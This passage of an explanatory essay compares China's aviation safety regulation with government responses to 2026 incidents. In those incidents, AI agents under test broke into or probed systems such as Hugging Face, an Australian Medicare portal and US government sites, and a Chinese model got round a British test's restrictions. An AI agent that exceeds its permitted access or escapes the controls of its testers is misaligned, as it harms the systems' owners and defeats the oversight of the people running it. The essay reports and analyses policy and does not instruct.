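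The threat of being refused entry by foreign governments probably had its greatest effect on what China chose to copy. Because every country with international airlines uses broadly the same standards, Chinese officials could adopt tested rules and have outsiders check the result. High-speed rail faced no such threat because its trains ran only within China, although a Beijing professor told Wang that the Wenzhou crash would slow exports of Chinese rail technology. The pressure for change in rail came mostly from passengers and the state's embarrassment.

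### The record, and two later crashes

Large commercial aircraft had a far lower accident rate in China than worldwide from 2008 to 2021, according to ICAO figures cited in *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* *Air Accidents and Safety Concerns in China*, from Facts and Details, gives undated rates of 0.29 accidents per million flying hours in China and 0.7 worldwide.

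A rate per flight is more useful, because take-off and landing carry much of the risk. Chinese airlines made very roughly 40 million flights between August 2010 and March 2022 and had two fatal crashes, at the beginning and end of that period. That is about 0.05 fatal crashes per million flights, compared with about 0.2 worldwide in the late 2010s. One more or one fewer crash would change the Chinese figure by half.

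The first of the two crashes happened on 24 August 2010, when a Henan Airlines jet hit the ground in thick fog short of the runway at Yichun, in north-east China. It killed 44 of the 96 people on board. Investigators found that the captain had kept descending without being able to see the runway, and they also criticised the airline's safety management. A year earlier China Southern, another state-owned airline, had decided to avoid night landings at Yichun because of the conditions there, but the regulator still allowed other airlines to make them.

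On 21 March 2022 China Eastern's flight MU5735, a Boeing 737-800, dived from cruising height into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Under international rules, investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) published a summary that April. The CAAC had found no problem with the crew's qualifications, the aircraft's maintenance or the weather. Both flight recorders were badly damaged. Two years after the crash the CAAC again reported no fault with the aircraft but gave no cause.

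American officials who had seen early data told reporters in May 2022 that someone in the cockpit had probably put the aircraft into its dive. Chinese investigators have not confirmed this, and the CAAC has not published a final report. If the officials are right, other airlines could learn from the crash about pilots' mental health or access to the cockpit. China's low accident rate shows that its airlines are safe to fly, but the regulator has been reluctant to explain this crash.

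### The Boeing 737 MAX

Foreign regulators had helped to raise China's standards, but in March 2019 the CAAC grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. A new 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The CAAC issued its order on 11 March. Chinese airlines had nearly 100 of the aircraft, about a quarter of those in service worldwide.

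The CAAC did not yet know the cause, but it pointed out that both aircraft were new and had crashed shortly after take-off. It wanted assurances from Boeing and the FAA before flights resumed. The FAA initially said the model was airworthy, and Boeing's chief executive assured President Trump by telephone that it was safe. European and other regulators grounded the model on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new evidence that the two flights had behaved similarly.

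The CAAC made Boeing show that the aircraft was safe, whereas the engineers at Thiokol had been expected to prove that Challenger was unsafe. Investigators later traced both crashes to the same flight-control software, so the caution was justified. Grounding the aircraft was also easier for the CAAC than for the FAA, which had certified the design and would be casting doubt on its own work and on a major American exporter.

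China also had interests other than safety, as it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, the C919. Boeing delivered 192 aircraft to China in 2018 and only 45 in 2019, according to the USC US-China Institute. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the MAX in January 2023, more than two years after the United States had cleared it. By then, safety concerns were difficult to separate from trade policy and the effects of the pandemic. The original order is easier to defend as a safety measure, because it grounded Chinese airlines' own aircraft and regulators in friendly countries reached the same decision a day later.

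Two months after the grounding, the CAAC's deputy head, Li Jian, warned that recent foreign accidents should make China pay more attention to the safety of the aircraft it builds itself, The Air Current reports. With the C919, the CAAC has the FAA's old problem of having to certify an aircraft that its own government badly wants to sell.

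## How governments responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into or probed outside computer systems without permission. Private developers, not state programmes, ran these agents, so unlike the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, no government had to explain a failure of its own. Governments still had to decide whether to slow AI development, check the companies more closely or carry on as before.

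### What the agents did

In June, an agent reached an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, reported that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests it had set up wrongly. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites.

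Nobody has shown that a criminal or a foreign government directed the agents, so measures against spies and hackers would have done little to prevent the incidents. Better isolation during tests might have helped, and so might giving someone the power to halt a test at the first sign of trouble. The incidents were also less visibly destructive than a reactor explosion or a train crash, which made it easier for governments to leave the repairs to the companies.

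According to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a global slowdown in advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

### Trump refuses to slow down

President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes", a term he also uses for climate change, and claimed that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Al Jazeera quoted these remarks in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

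In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead allows the leading team to take more precautions, but Trump treated any delay as a waste of the US lead.

Many voters were more worried than Trump. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* cites a late-September Politico poll in which two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Among the Trump supporters polled, 44% would prefer to pause AI development if possible.

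### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump hosted Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the White House. All six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The Czech news site iDNES.cz lists four commitments in the accord (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Officials and the companies met on 3 December and set dates for these commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

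| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Controls that track what AI systems can do | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to monitor the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
| An external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board to oversee this work | The companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to announce a roadmap by the end of December for technical controls that stop models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a phrase that comes close to describing what happened at Hugging Face. They have to produce only a plan and a timetable by that date, which is more than five months after the attack.

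Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. Each company hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to upset a client. The commitments announced in December do not allow the auditor to delay a model or require the audit findings to be published. A board committee could overrule managers and order a delay, but its members also answer to shareholders who want the company to beat its competitors.

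These arrangements could still improve safety. A company with a monitoring team may notice an escaped agent sooner, and a critical audit report would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance after an accident. In Gan's model, however, the accord does not slow the race.

The government may eventually be able to enforce some of the promises. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised its compliance while secretly ignoring the accord might face legal action. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering turning the framework into binding regulation.

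### A task force to keep America ahead

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump wrote that it would coordinate federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect Americans' interests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and that it will consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

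The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, a day after the last of the accord's deadlines. The members include the vice-president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose Barrier Removal Board can waive testing requirements for military AI, is also a member.

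A report cannot bind a company, but the Force could still matter because its members run agencies with legal powers and can take a recommendation directly to the president. But its first stated aim is American leadership, so anyone who wants it to recommend a slower pace has to argue against the purpose Trump created it for.

One member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, and it can go to court if a company refuses to hand them over or has misled its customers. It therefore has more power over the companies than anyone has under the accord. The investigation has not limited how fast they may develop models.

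Ruberry describes Ferguson as co-head of the Force with Clayton. Ferguson is therefore responsible both for investigating the companies and for helping them stay ahead of China, the conflict of interest that INSAG, the nuclear safety group, asked governments to avoid. The incidents may not have prompted the investigation, because Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

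### What remains for CAISI

The US government already had a civilian body for testing frontier models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It can tell a company about a weakness but, like Britain's institute, cannot block a model's release.

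The responses to the incidents left CAISI with a supporting role. NSPM-11 had already assigned testing for military and intelligence use to the national security agencies, and under the accord the companies choose their own auditors. CAISI could be most useful by providing a common set of tests. Without one, six auditors could apply six different standards, and a company could pass an audit whose method would have missed the faults behind the summer's incidents.

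### Federal prosecutors and state laws

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks them to, prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI investigation or bringing charges.

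The memo is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. A prosecutor could also investigate a test in which an agent broke into a website. But American computer crime law generally depends on intent, and a developer that lost control of its agents may not have intended any break-in. The memo also asks the task force to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

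The new group takes over the work of an AI task force that the department created in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. Illinois and California are among the states with such laws. The administration presents the group's lawyers as protecting Americans from misuse, but the group has inherited the task force's work, so they could also try to overturn some of the few binding rules on developers.

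California's governor signed the state's law on frontier models in September 2025, before the incidents. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not limit how fast a company may train its models.

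The law may also fit the 2026 incidents poorly. As signed, it treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that breaks into a website without physically hurting anyone falls outside this definition. The law also covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute both conditions.

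### Congress before and after the midterm elections

Congress had not passed a law in response to the incidents by early December. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Senator Mark Kelly's two June bills on human responsibility for military AI had not passed either. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

The Democrats will take control of Congress in January after the elections of 3 November. An early count in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* gives them at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats. Both that article and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predict that the Democrats will investigate AI companies' dealings with the administration. Congressional committees can force witnesses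 to testify, so they could also find out how the incidents happened and who knew about them.

Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome opposition, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes). Democrats would need Republican support or Trump's consent. Some Democrats want a far-reaching law, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

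Trump's position has softened a little. After the election he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, though not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He has not said which regulations he would consider reasonable. Pressure over technology outages in the United States also led him to replace the White House's cyber director, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

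### Australia, the European Union and China

Australia opened an inquiry after one of the agents reached a public service there. An inquiry can establish what happened and recommend changes, but it does not itself restrict a developer. In December 2025, the government had decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of introducing mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. It can improve security on its own portals more easily than it can change how a foreign company tests its agents.

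The European Commission asked developers for information about the incidents. The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If necessary, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market, a power no American agency has over civilian models.

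These powers work best once a company sells a model in Europe. It is less clear how far they apply to a model that an American company is still testing on its own computers. Agents escaped during this kind of testing in July. China's filing rules for chatbots have the same gap.

The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, until December 2027, and its duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. The delay took effect in late July, soon after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the Commission had proposed it in November 2025, partly because technical standards were not ready. It therefore reflects an existing wish to reduce the burden on business, which the incidents did not reverse. The delay applies to particular uses of AI, so the Commission kept its powers over frontier models.

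China responded mostly with guidance and diplomacy. Its new safety framework is advisory, and its mandatory standard for agents is still being prepared. Beijing did not announce a slowdown, even after the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a British test in August. China's foreign ministry complained before President Xi's visit to Washington in September that "narratives of threat" were hindering cooperation on AI.

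### A channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, shortly before Trump received Xi at the White House. The two governments then described the result differently.

The White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. It said Trump and Xi had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). The Chinese account was more modest. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could "continue" an AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

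The difference is partly one of wording, but it also affects what the talks should cover. "Misuse" suggests that somebody is using AI to do harm, whereas an "incident" can be an accident. If the two governments discussed only misuse, they could leave out the failures that had just occurred.

A channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack and share information to help stop it. But they could share only what they knew. The Hugging Face attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July. The channel would be more useful if developers had to warn their government within hours.

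On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He also feared that a joint venture would give away secrets. That fear is a reasonable objection to building models together, but a weaker one to cooperating on safety, since two countries can compare ways of testing an agent without showing each other how they trained it.

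### Did the November meeting take place?

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for serious incidents. The last aim suggests that the channel announced in September was not yet working.

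Xi and Trump discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session. News accounts of the visit describe the leaders' talks but mention no separate meeting of AI officials and no agreed text. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough.

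Trump's public statements that week were hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He then told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At a press conference on 20 November he said "whoever wins SI wins" and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", without giving details or a date. He may object to rules made by many countries but accept a deal between two.

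Bessent described the most specific result of the talks, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, who thinks commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions people must make.

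The understanding does not define "major action", and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. It is broader but less firm than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that earlier commitment.

### Which measures could slow development?

Most of the measures add information or checks. Some, including CAISI's tests, California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, predate the incidents. The table also includes a later measure aimed at China's access to computing power. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which companies can otherwise use over the internet without owning. China's government objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US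 relations* (2026).

| Measure | Is it binding? | Who can enforce it? | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Nobody directly | Adds checks |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | Members' agencies, if they act on its report | None so far |
| FTC investigation | Companies must answer legal demands | The FTC, through the courts | None so far |
| CAISI tests | No | Nobody | Adds checks |
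| California's frontier AI law | Yes | The state's attorney general | Adds checks |
| Australia's inquiry | No | Depends on what the government does next | None so far |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The European Commission | Adds checks, but the Commission can withdraw a model from the market |
| China's safety framework | No | Regulators can use it as a yardstick | Adds checks |
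| US–China channel and dialogue | No | Nobody | None |
| US limits on remote access to chips | Yes | The Commerce Department | Slows Chinese developers |

The American measure most clearly designed to slow anyone's AI development was aimed at a rival, although the best-known incidents involved American companies.

### A security matter or another reason to be first?

One view, supported by good evidence, is that the incidents made AI safety a matter of national security. The head of American intelligence now leads the government's work on AI, the Justice Department has a special task force, and two presidents who disagree about much else have discussed how to handle AI accidents. People who can command money and attention now deal with subjects once left to technical institutes. Even Trump, who calls the technology "almost completely good", told the Shenzhen summit that "we have to be careful".

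Security officials tend to look for an enemy, but no enemy was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Justice Department's memo is mostly about foreign states and criminals. Bessent went further and told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", which is untrue of the Hugging Face attack. Officials who expect danger to come from abroad are less likely to ask whether an American laboratory has isolated its tests properly.

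The other view is that the incidents strengthened the wish to be first. Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous foreign models was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier". On this reasoning, each new example of what agents can do makes it more urgent to have the most capable ones. The argument is partly right, because defenders need good models to find weaknesses before attackers do, but having good models does not help when the defender's own model escapes.

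Officials wanted to be first in AI before the incidents, as Trump's 2025 order on AI dominance and Hegseth's memo show. The incidents gave them a new argument for this goal, that winning the race is itself a safety measure.

In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan suggests that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. This combination fits the American record better than either aim alone. A larger lead could make development safer, but only if American companies had to use the extra time for testing, and none of the American measures adopted since the incidents requires that.
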